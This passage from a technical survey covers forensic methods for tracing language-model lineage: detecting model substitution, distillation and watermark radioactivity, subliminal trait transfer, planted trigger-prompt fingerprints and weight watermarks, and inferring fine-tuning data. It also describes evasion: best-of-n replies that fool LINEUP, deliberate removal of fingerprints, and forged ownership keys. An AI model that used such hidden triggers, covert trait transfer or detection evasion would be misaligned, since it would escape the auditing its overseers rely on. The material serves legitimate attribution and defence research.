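To find the cause, Tian had other models paraphrase the earlier replies. Paraphrasing removed much of the effect, and rewriting the replies in a third model's style made the substitute resemble that model more. The substitute was therefore imitating style, not just repeating content.

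Long conversations can also cause tests to wrongly flag an honest provider. Some tests prompt a model for random numbers and compare its answers with those from fresh conversations. Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in fresh conversations, but after a long one it gave 7 in 77% of cases. With a threshold based on fresh conversations, these tests wrongly flagged Gemma in every long session and Sonnet in 28% of them.

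Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares replies to the same conversation. At each turn, the examiner sends the full history to the official model several times and uses a classifier to score how typical each reply is of that model. The p-value for the turn is

u = (k + V) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of official replies, k is how many of them score lower than the suspect's, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. (Ties need a small adjustment.) If the service is honest, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere, however the conversation has affected the model's style.

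With four official replies, even a last-place ranking gives a u anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so a single turn is weak evidence. LINEUP therefore combines several turns by Fisher's method. After four turns, it detected 81% of substitutions for Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The 16 official replies, four for each turn, cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

LINEUP tests whether a service is running the advertised model, not whether the service's model descends from it. An examiner tracing descent can usually avoid the problem by starting fresh conversations and giving every model identical prompts, but a reseller that switches models later would pass such a test.

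The official replies also have to be recent and use the same settings. When Tian collected them two to four days late, LINEUP wrongly flagged three of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. A reseller that knows the scoring method can generate several replies and send the most convincing one. In tests on open models, choosing the best of eight reduced the detection rate from 90% to 78%, at eight times the cost of generating replies.

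## Detecting training on another model's outputs

A distilled student learns from its teacher's answers but normally starts from its own initialization, so comparing the two models' weights finds no link. (A student that shares the teacher's base model is a partial exception.)

A student model may pick up its teacher's phrasing, answer format, refusals and mistakes, but it could have learned most of these from other sources. Shared mistakes on unpublished material, such as the bamboo-slip characters in the Llama3-V dispute, are much better evidence than a shared style.

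Output that identifies a model as ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence here too, because the model could have learned it from the many chatbot conversations that people have posted online. Sometimes the identification may be correct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own models'. If so, an examiner who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may have received replies from Claude. Examiners can avoid this problem by running the published weights.

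### Comparing a student with candidate teachers

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the examiner has the student's weights and can query each candidate teacher, but has none of the training data. Their method for image classifiers has four steps:

1. Train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, until the student classifies its images confidently and responds to them internally much as it did to its training images.
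2. Give the generated images to the student and to every candidate.
3. For each image, compute 1/(D + ε), where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Average these scores and pick the candidate with the highest average.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates 62% of the time with one image and 87% with 100, compared with 25% for guessing. On the harder ImageNet set, with three candidates, accuracy rose from 47% to 75%. Another test covered ten public image generators distilled from three teachers, comparing the pictures each model produced from an empty prompt. Accuracy was 89% with one picture and 100% with 50.

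This procedure always returns a teacher, even if the student has none. Shi and colleagues tested a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of image generators, ten of which were true teacher-student pairs. It was right 86% of the time with 50 inputs and 80% with 100, but answering "no" every time would have been right 67% of the time. The method also fails when the teacher's influence is weak. When matching the teacher made up less than half of the training objective, a student was sometimes no closer to its teacher than to an independent model.

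Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work. Step 1 would need replacing, because it relies on averages stored in batch normalization layers, which language models normally don't have.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detecting distillation in a language model outright as "quite difficult" and adds an earlier checkpoint of the student for comparison. If the newer checkpoint prefers one teacher's answers much more than the older one did, that teacher is the best candidate. The comparison removes similarities that the student already had, but not those that come from newer web text, which may also contain the teacher's answers. The paper also notes that, in practice, candidate teachers may be distilled from each other.

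Other methods need different information. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reviews several, including a classifier based on grammatical patterns that has no built-in way to reject every candidate. The paper's own method, SCOUT, uses only text from the current student and the candidate teachers. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces a student's reasoning steps back to possible teachers. For a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method favoured R1 over OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but a random choice between the two would also be right half the time. The paper reasonably claims only that the method can identify the teacher "to some extent".

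### Traces of watermarked text

The evidence can be much stronger if the teacher's owner watermarked its outputs. In one common scheme, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a quarter of the vocabulary, and the teacher slightly favours these tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a student trained on such text inherits a faint version of this preference, which the paper calls radioactivity.

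The marked tokens after one pair of tokens are unrelated to those after another, so the student shows the preference only after pairs that it met in watermarked training text. Ordinary prompts produce too few of these pairs. If the student's weights are available, the owner can test it more efficiently:

1. Feed watermarked text from the teacher into the student.
2. At each position, record the student's prediction for the next token.
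3. Use the key and the previous two tokens to check whether the prediction is marked.
4. Skip any three-token combination already counted, and any pair that appeared earlier in the text the student can see.
5. Compare the share of marked predictions with the 25% expected by chance.

If g is the observed share, γ the expected share and N the number of tokens scored, then

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N).

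Suppose 25.5% of a student's predictions are marked. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tokens the owner scores:

| Tokens scored | Marked tokens expected | Marked tokens found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 255 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,550 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 25,500 | 3.65 | 0.0001 |
| 225,000 | 56,250 | 57,375 | 5.48 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

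The excess grows in proportion to N, but its typical random variation grows only with the square root of N. Sander and colleagues use the exact binomial distribution, which gives almost the same values.

"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" (Sander et al., 2024) reports a test for whether a student model was trained on another model's watermarked outputs. The student was Llama 1 7B, fine-tuned on 100,000 instructions and answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. When 5% of that data was watermarked, scoring 225,000 tokens gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even though the watermark's owner did not know which texts the student had seen. If the owner had kept those texts, 1% was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With access only to the student's written answers and no record of the training texts, the owner needed about 10% watermarked data to get below 10⁻⁵, and had to generate about 1.5 million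 tokens from the student.

Step 4 is essential for avoiding false positives. Without it, when the researchers tested the written answers of student models that had not been trained on watermarked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, because the prompts were watermarked and the answers repeated parts of them. With step 4, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

The owner also has to choose the key before looking at the student model. Someone who tried 100,000 keys would expect about one to give a p-value of 10⁻⁵ or lower by chance.

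Further training weakens the trace that watermarked outputs leave in a model. After a second fine-tuning on human-written text, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. The watermark's design matters more. In a smaller test, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.04 when the watermark depended on the previous four tokens instead of one, because longer sequences recur less often in training.

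Even a tiny p-value does not show how the teacher's text reached the student. The developer may have queried the teacher, bought transcripts from a reseller, or collected answers that other people had posted online.

### Signatures designed to survive distillation

Ordinary watermarks favour every marked token equally, including ones the student is unlikely to learn to use. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the tokens that should affect the student most. The owner doesn't know which student will train on the outputs, so they use a smaller stand-in model. If the stand-in gives token t the probability qₜ and gives all the marked tokens together the probability L, the teacher's score for t changes in proportion to

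qₜ(1 − L) if t is marked, and −qₜL if it is not.

With L = 0.5, a marked token with probability 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with probability 0.001 gets 0.0005. An unmarked token with probability 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.15.

To test a student, the owner measures the average probability g that it gives to marked tokens across n contexts. The p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

This formula is deliberately cautious. For the 225,000-token example above, it gives about 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

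In a test on school mathematics problems, the method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary watermark, with the teacher answering equally well in both cases. A p-value of 0.01 is still too weak to support a public accusation. If g stayed the same, using four times as many contexts would raise the p-value to the fourth power, so it would fall from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) considers someone who steals a watermarked mixture-of-experts model, distils it into an ordinary student model and publishes only the student's text. The researchers generated 40,000 passages with a watermarked teacher and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on them. Their detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts when the teacher was OLMoE and 81.1% when it was a DeepSeek model. For students of unwatermarked teachers, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%, slightly above the 1% target. The paper recommends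 including such students in the background distribution. All the fine-tuning text came from the watermarked teacher, so the detection rate would probably be lower if a developer mixed in other data.

None of these marks can help with answers collected before the owner started adding them, as *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* points out.

### Subliminal learning

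A student model can also inherit a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

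The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, and according to the paper, they share an initialization. The researchers also proved a limited mathematical version. If teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher has taken one small training step, then one small step of imitation on any inputs can't move the student away from the teacher. In symbols, their weight differences from the shared start satisfy

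Δ_student · Δ_teacher ≥ 0.

This suggests two forensic tests. An owner could give a model an odd but harmless preference and check whether models suspected of training on its outputs have it too. An examiner could also fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on numbers generated by a model with a known trait. If the copy picks up the trait, the suspect and the model that generated the numbers probably share a base model. The second test could be useful for a closed model that customers can fine-tune but not download. When the full weights are available, comparing them directly takes less work and is more reliable.

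A negative result is weak evidence that a model was not trained on another's outputs. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2025) traced the effect to a few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree, and found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A bigger limitation is that the effect depends on the two models sharing a base. If a company pretrains its own model and then distils a competitor's, its model should not inherit traits this way, and most public accusations are of that kind.

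### The 2026 distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the campaigns to the three companies using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and some confirmation from other companies. It reports that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

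Anthropic's September report accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |
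| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

These figures count exchanges, not training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. SenseTime reportedly bought transcripts from data vendors, so a company may have trained on more than its own traffic shows.

Account records can be strong evidence of who queried Claude and what they asked for, but they are weaker evidence that the answers went into a particular released model. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't report a test of released weights in either of its statements. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

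None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February statement. The dispute resumed in July over US claims that Moonshot had distilled Claude to build Kimi K3. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar allegations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory. It names six companies and alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable.

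The advisory alleges that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. This can't be right as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. This defends the practice in general but doesn't address what any one company did. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

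Anthropic could probably test some of its claims without a watermark. Sander and colleagues found that membership inference alone can give very strong evidence of training when the owner has the exact training texts and the student's weights. Anthropic has records of the exchanges, and Kimi K3's weights are public. An examiner could have the same version of Claude answer the logged prompts again, with the same settings, and check whether Kimi assigns higher probabilities to the logged answers than to the new ones. A model that merely writes like Claude should show no such difference. However, the test might find nothing if Moonshot rewrote the answers before training.

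## Fingerprints and watermarks planted before release

A developer who expects others to copy a model can plant a mark in it before publishing the weights. The mark is most useful when the suspect model and its alleged parent share an ancestor, because a mark added to the alleged parent after it was derived from that ancestor should be passed on only to the alleged parent's derivatives.

The mark can be a message in the weights, a set of secret prompts with trained answers, or a change to the weights that leaves a statistical trace in everything the model writes. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of copyright auditing, calls all of these watermarks, but researchers who use secret prompts usually call their marks fingerprints.

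### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first method, which they tested on a small image classifier:

1. Choose a layer and average its filters (the small grids of weights that scan an image). This gives a list of M numbers, w, that does not depend on the order of the filters.
2. Choose a message of T bits and a secret key X, a table of random numbers with T rows and M columns.
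3. Train the network as usual, but add a penalty for weights that don't spell out the message.
4. To read bit j, multiply row j of the key by w, entry by entry, and add up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.

The training objective is E = E₀ + λE_R, where E₀ is the ordinary error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ).

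Here bⱼ is the bit the developer wants and σ is the logistic function. For example, suppose w is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and one row of the key is (1, 2, −1). The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the bit is 0. If the developer wants a 1, training might move w to (0.3, 0.05, 0.25), which makes the sum 0.15 and the bit 1.

Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into 576 averaged weights. The classifier's error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the message. Writing the message into a finished network, without training on the original task at the same time, raised the error rate to 10.57%. All 256 bits survived fine-tuning and also survived pruning 65% of the layer's weights, but two bits were wrong after pruning 80%. The message must have fewer bits than there are averaged weights, or the weights can't encode every bit at once.

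If the developer chose the key without reference to the suspect's weights, each bit has a 50% chance of being right by accident, whatever those weights are, so the chance of all 256 bits being right is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

An examiner needs the suspect model's weights to read the message, and can usually compare those weights directly with the parent's. But a developer who gives each recipient a different message can also use it to find out whose copy leaked.

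### Secret prompts with trained answers

Secret prompts work even if the suspect is available only through an API. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple version:

1. Write ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT".
2. Give them all the same answer, the Japanese word for "hedgehog".
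3. Add five ordinary instructions for each secret prompt, so that the model doesn't start producing nonsense elsewhere, and fine-tune it on the resulting 60 examples. This takes less than a minute for a model with 13 billion weights.
4. Later, send the ten prompts to a suspect and count the correct answers.

When the researchers trained all the weights this way, later fine-tuning by a user left only 32–44% of the answers intact in ten of the eleven models. Far more answers survived when the researchers put the secret text inside a natural-looking conversation and trained only on the answer. In 12 tests of this method on four models, every answer survived in 11 tests and 75% survived in the other.

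Another variant kept every answer in all eleven models, but a match shows only where a suspect model's embeddings came from, not where the rest of its weights did. The developer trains only the embeddings and a small add-on, which stays private. To test a suspect, the examiner puts its embeddings into the developer's own model along with the add-on.

Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each secret answer. The chance that it gives at least five of the ten is

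P = Σ C(10, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 5 to 10,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from ten. Almost all of the total comes from the first term, 252 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.951. The answer is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 41 million. If the chance for each prompt were 10% instead, the result would be 0.0016, or about one in 600, so the examiner should measure that chance on unrelated models.

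The calculation also assumes that the ten results are independent, which is doubtful when all ten prompts have the same answer. An unrelated model that happened to respond to gibberish with "hedgehog" could pass every test. Using ten different answers would make this much less likely.

### How many prompts a model can hold

Testing a model can reveal the fingerprint prompts used, so a set of ten may soon run out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) assume that each prompt works only once, so they try to plant thousands.

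Their prompts are the openings of ordinary English sentences. To choose an answer, they rank the model's possible next tokens from most to least likely, skip the top ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. This answer is unusual but still sensible, so the model needs to change less to learn it than to learn a random word.

The researchers planted 24,576 such prompts in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Earlier methods that also used natural prompts, but with random answers, noticeably damaged the model beyond 256 prompts. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction set, 77% of answers survived when the model held 1,024 prompts, compared with 8.9% when the answers were random. When it held 8,192 prompts, over 60% survived.

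To protect the model's abilities, the researchers repeatedly pull its weights back toward their original values and mix in ordinary text. These measures raised the benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but reduced the share of the 1,024 answers that survived from 97% to 77%.

Choosing each answer at random from k options also limits the false positive rate without any assumption about how unrelated models behave. If the examiner sends M prompts and requires at least m correct answers, then

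false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3, an unrelated model has a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ of getting 60 out of 100 answers right. For five out of ten, the upper bound is 0.57, which is too high to be useful. The original model gave the answers an average probability of only 1.4%, so the real false positive rate is probably far lower if unrelated models also give them low probabilities.

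A developer with many prompts can also give each recipient a different selection. In a simulation of 2,048 copies with about 500 prompts each, the developer could almost always identify at least one of three recipients who had pooled their copies.

### A weight change that marks every text

Services can watermark text by adjusting token probabilities as the model writes, but anyone who runs published weights can skip that step. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) puts the watermark in the weights instead. The developer adds a small random number to every entry of one MLP matrix and publishes the modified weights. The random numbers, ξ, come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and serve as the secret key.

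To test a text y written in response to a prompt x, the developer goes back to the original, unmarked model and computes the gradient

g = ∇ log p(y | x),

which is the direction in which changing the matrix would most increase the probability of the text. The marked model's weights are shifted by ξ, so the texts it writes tend to be ones that this shift made more likely, and g tends to point partly along ξ. The detection statistic measures how well they line up:

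ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖).

If a matrix has two entries, with ξ = (0.02, 0.01), σ = 0.01 and g = (3, 4), then ξ · g = 0.10 and σ‖g‖ = 0.05, so ψ = 2. The p-value is 1 − Φ(ψ) ≈ 0.023, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

This p-value is exact for text from any person or unrelated model. If the text is independent of the key, g is a fixed direction, and a Gaussian vector's component has the same distribution along any fixed direction. The developer therefore does not need a background distribution of unrelated models.

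A developer can also distil a watermark into the weights by training the model to imitate a version of itself that favours a secret list of tokens at each step. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) uses less compute by editing only the last matrix, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. The edit makes the model favour one of several secret token lists depending on the meaning of the preceding text. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and unmarked models. Its typical score on unmarked text depends on who wrote the text, so the score doesn't give a valid p-value.

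Estimates of how much watermarks reduce text quality differ. Block and colleagues report essentially no loss from GaussMark. Bakshi and colleagues compared watermarks at settings that made the text about equally predictable to another model, a common measure of quality. OpenStamp identified at least 99.9% of marked texts, while GaussMark and the distilled watermark identified 45–55%. OpenStamp also had no statistically detectable effect on three benchmarks.

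### Durability

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it in common ways, and used it to generate 100 texts of 200 tokens each. The table shows the share of texts they could still identify as watermarked at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
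| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to four bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 100% | 94% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning do little harm to a watermark because they are designed to preserve a model's outputs, which carry the watermark. Four-bit quantization is sometimes an exception. *VertMark* (2026), which marks models for specialist fields such as medicine, reports that its mark weakened substantially in several four-bit tests, although some of those models had also lost much of their ability. Fine-tuning does more damage because it trains the model to imitate text that has no watermark.

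Detection also depends on what the model is asked to write. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on Alpaca, they could still detect OpenStamp in every continuation of a news article, but in only 70% of answers to instructions. For the distilled watermark, the figures were 95% and 9%. These tests allowed 1% false positives. An examiner should therefore ask a fine-tuned chatbot to continue ordinary prose as well as answer questions.

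These rates are for identifying a single text, but an examiner tracing lineage can generate as many texts as they need, so a watermark too weak to identify one text may still identify the model. Even after the longest fine-tuning run in the table, GaussMark flagged 29 of 100 texts, compared with about five expected for unrelated text. Counting flagged texts doesn't give an exact p-value, because every test uses the same key and the results may be correlated. The examiner can keep the p-value exact by adding up the gradients for all the texts and computing ψ once. The examiner would also have to consider distillation, since a student model trained on marked text can inherit a trace of the watermark.

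Merging with the unmarked original is harsher on a watermark than most real merges, which combine several derivatives of the marked release. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested these more typical merges in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They distil a watermark as usual, but at every training step they temporarily mix the model with its unmarked original and train the mixture to show the watermark. With slerp merges, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Merging two fine-tunes restored some of the watermark that each had lost. Fine-tuning alone still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40% on other subjects.

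These results all concern changes that people make for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that deliberate removal has defeated many planted marks, including the prompts of Nasery and colleagues. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent.

When the suspect model's weights are available, intrinsic tests are usually more durable than planted marks. The independence tests still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after very long further training, while 500 steps of fine-tuning hid GaussMark in about half of the texts. Planted marks are more useful when the suspect model is available only through an API, and for telling sibling models apart.

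### False claims of ownership

A successful test shows that a key fits a model, but a dishonest claimant could take someone else's published model and work out a key that fits it. For a message in the weights, finding such a key requires no training. In the earlier example, the row (1, 2, −1) gave the bit 0 for the original weights, and reversing its signs to (−1, −2, 1) changes the bit to 1. A claimant can make any model appear to contain any message by reversing every row that gives the wrong bit. For secret prompts, the claimant can send the model strange questions, record the answers, and say they planted them.

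A developer can rule this out by committing to the key before release:

1. Put the key, or the prompts and answers, in a file with the test procedure and the threshold for a match. Add a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents.
2. Publish a hash of the file somewhere with a reliable date.
3. In a dispute, reveal the file. Anyone can check that it matches the hash and repeat the test.

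As with a record of training order, the hash has to predate the claimant's first access to the suspect model. The developer should commit to only one key for each release, or disclose them all, since someone with thousands of dated hashes could reveal only the one that happened to match. For secret prompts, it makes sense to hash each prompt-answer pair separately, so that the developer can prove one claim without revealing every pair.

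Another safeguard is to prevent claimants from choosing the answers. Nasery and colleagues describe Chain & Hash, a 2024 method by Russinovich and Salem in which the prompts' answers are specific to each owner. A claimant who has to use those answers can't just copy whatever the model outputs. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* suggests that preventing false claims may require a trusted third party, who could also run the tests without showing the prompts to either side.

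A model can carry two people's marks. In a preliminary experiment, Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit message to networks that were already marked. This corrupted between 0.4% and 30.9% of the first message's bits, depending on the layer. Even in the worst case, about 177 of the 256 bits were still correct, and the probability of matching that many by chance is less than one in a billion. If someone adds their own mark to a copied model, the copy will contain both marks but the original release will contain only the first. Comparing the two models and checking the dated hashes should show who copied whom.

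A mark can show that a suspect model descends from the marked release, but not that the release was original. Someone who marks a lightly edited copy of Llama can trace derivatives of that copy, but the mark gives them no claim to Llama itself.

### Models already published without a mark

As Shao and colleagues point out, a developer can't use a planted mark to protect a model that is already public. Marking the next version only helps trace derivatives of that version, and people can keep building from the old one. OpenStamp also can't be added to a new copy of public weights, because it requires the developer to keep the original final matrix private. Examiners have to rely on intrinsic fingerprints for derivatives of unmarked releases.

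## Inferring what a fine-tuned model was trained on

If an examiner knows the base model and has both sets of weights, the difference between them contains everything fine-tuning changed. These changes are usually spread across the whole model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Only two of the 339 tensors in Qwen2.5-7B were identical in both versions, and none of the 291 in Llama 3.1 8B. The change ranged from about 0.6% of the size of the base weights for Mistral v0.3 to 11–16% for Llama 3.2 models. A list of changed tensors is therefore little help, and the examiner has to study the direction of the change.

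In plain gradient descent, each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current example. The weight difference is the sum of these steps:

θ_f − θ₀ = −η Σₜ ∇ℓ(xₜ; θₜ),

where θ₀ is the base model, θ_f the fine-tuned one, η the step size, and ∇ℓ(xₜ; θₜ) the gradient of the error on example xₜ. Different examples can add up to the same total. Steps of (1, 2) and (3, 0) make (4, 2), and so do two steps of (2, 1). Most methods therefore recover the subject of the training, a new behaviour, or texts that would have had a similar effect. To recover actual records, an examiner usually has to get the model to repeat them.

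### Choosing texts that would cause the same change

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a pool of public text for a subset B that would push the base model toward the fine-tuned one. Their objective is to maximise

Σ −∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B.

(The paper leaves out the minus sign, but training moves weights against the gradient.)

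Taken literally, this formula scores each text separately, so the best subset would be the highest-scoring texts, which tend to be nearly alike. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1), and three texts would move the weights by (3, 1), (3, 0.9) and (0.8, 3). The first two have the highest scores, but their total, (6, 1.9), has a cosine of 0.89 with the weight difference. Replacing the second text with the third gives a total of (3.8, 4) and a cosine above 0.99.

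The paper's method, SELECT, takes the combined effect into account:

1. For a classification task, use the fine-tuned model to label every text in the pool.
2. Compute each text's gradient for the last layer only, at several points on a straight line between the two models.
3. Compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products.
4. Add texts one at a time, choosing each for its effect on the running total.

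The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples, selected 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and trained a new model on those texts. The table shows the new model's accuracy.

| Task | Random texts | Highest individual scores | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 66% | 48% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40% | 20% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55% | 53% | 64% | 81% |

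On AG News, SELECT closed nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap between training on random texts and training on the true data. However, the texts it selected were only slightly more similar to the true data than random texts were. Their distance from the true data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random texts and 0.685 for a sample of the true data. SELECT finds a working substitute for the dataset, so an examiner should not present the selected texts as the training data.

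The pool also has to contain suitable material. For AG News, accuracy was 36% with a pool of film reviews and 79% with a pool of Wikipedia passages. Adding some of the true data to the pool improved results, and the researchers suggest that this approach could locate leaked training data. But random selection from a better pool would improve too, so this result alone doesn't show that SELECT can pick out the real records.

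SELECT also worked on language models fine-tuned on ordinary documents. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. For the 1-billion-weight version, choosing the most predictable texts did almost as well as SELECT, with a perplexity of 2.63 compared with 2.61 for SELECT.

### Finding the subject from unrelated text

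Fine-tuning on a narrow subject affects a model even when it processes something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this effect to identify the subject:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
3. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result at each position.
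4. Translate the average difference into the tokens it most resembles.
5. Add a scaled-up copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes, and read the output.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, step 4 produced words such as "Culinary", and step 5 produced text about cake in response to a request for a joke.

The researchers tested 33 models, most of them trained on invented facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game. They gave the results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models and scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30%. An investigator that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts, identified the broad subject for 39% and reached the same detail score on 1%.

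One model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The investigator correctly identified the preference, although the training data never mentioned cats. The method therefore recovers what the model learned, which may not appear in the training data.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by always making baking-related text more likely. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, which is consistent with this explanation.

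Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it to the background level in Llama 3.2 1B, although that model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. An investigator who finds no subject therefore has only weak evidence that the model had no specialised training, since the developer could easily have mixed in ordinary text.

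Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get better results from mixtures by comparing output scores instead of activations. For each position in a sample of web text, they calculate

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x),

where ℓᵛ_FT(x) and ℓᵛ_B(x) are the scores that the fine-tuned and base models give to token v after text x. They list the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then count how often each token appears on these lists. A model trained on baking might favour "cake" slightly in thousands of unrelated contexts without ever ranking it first, so its ordinary output would look normal.

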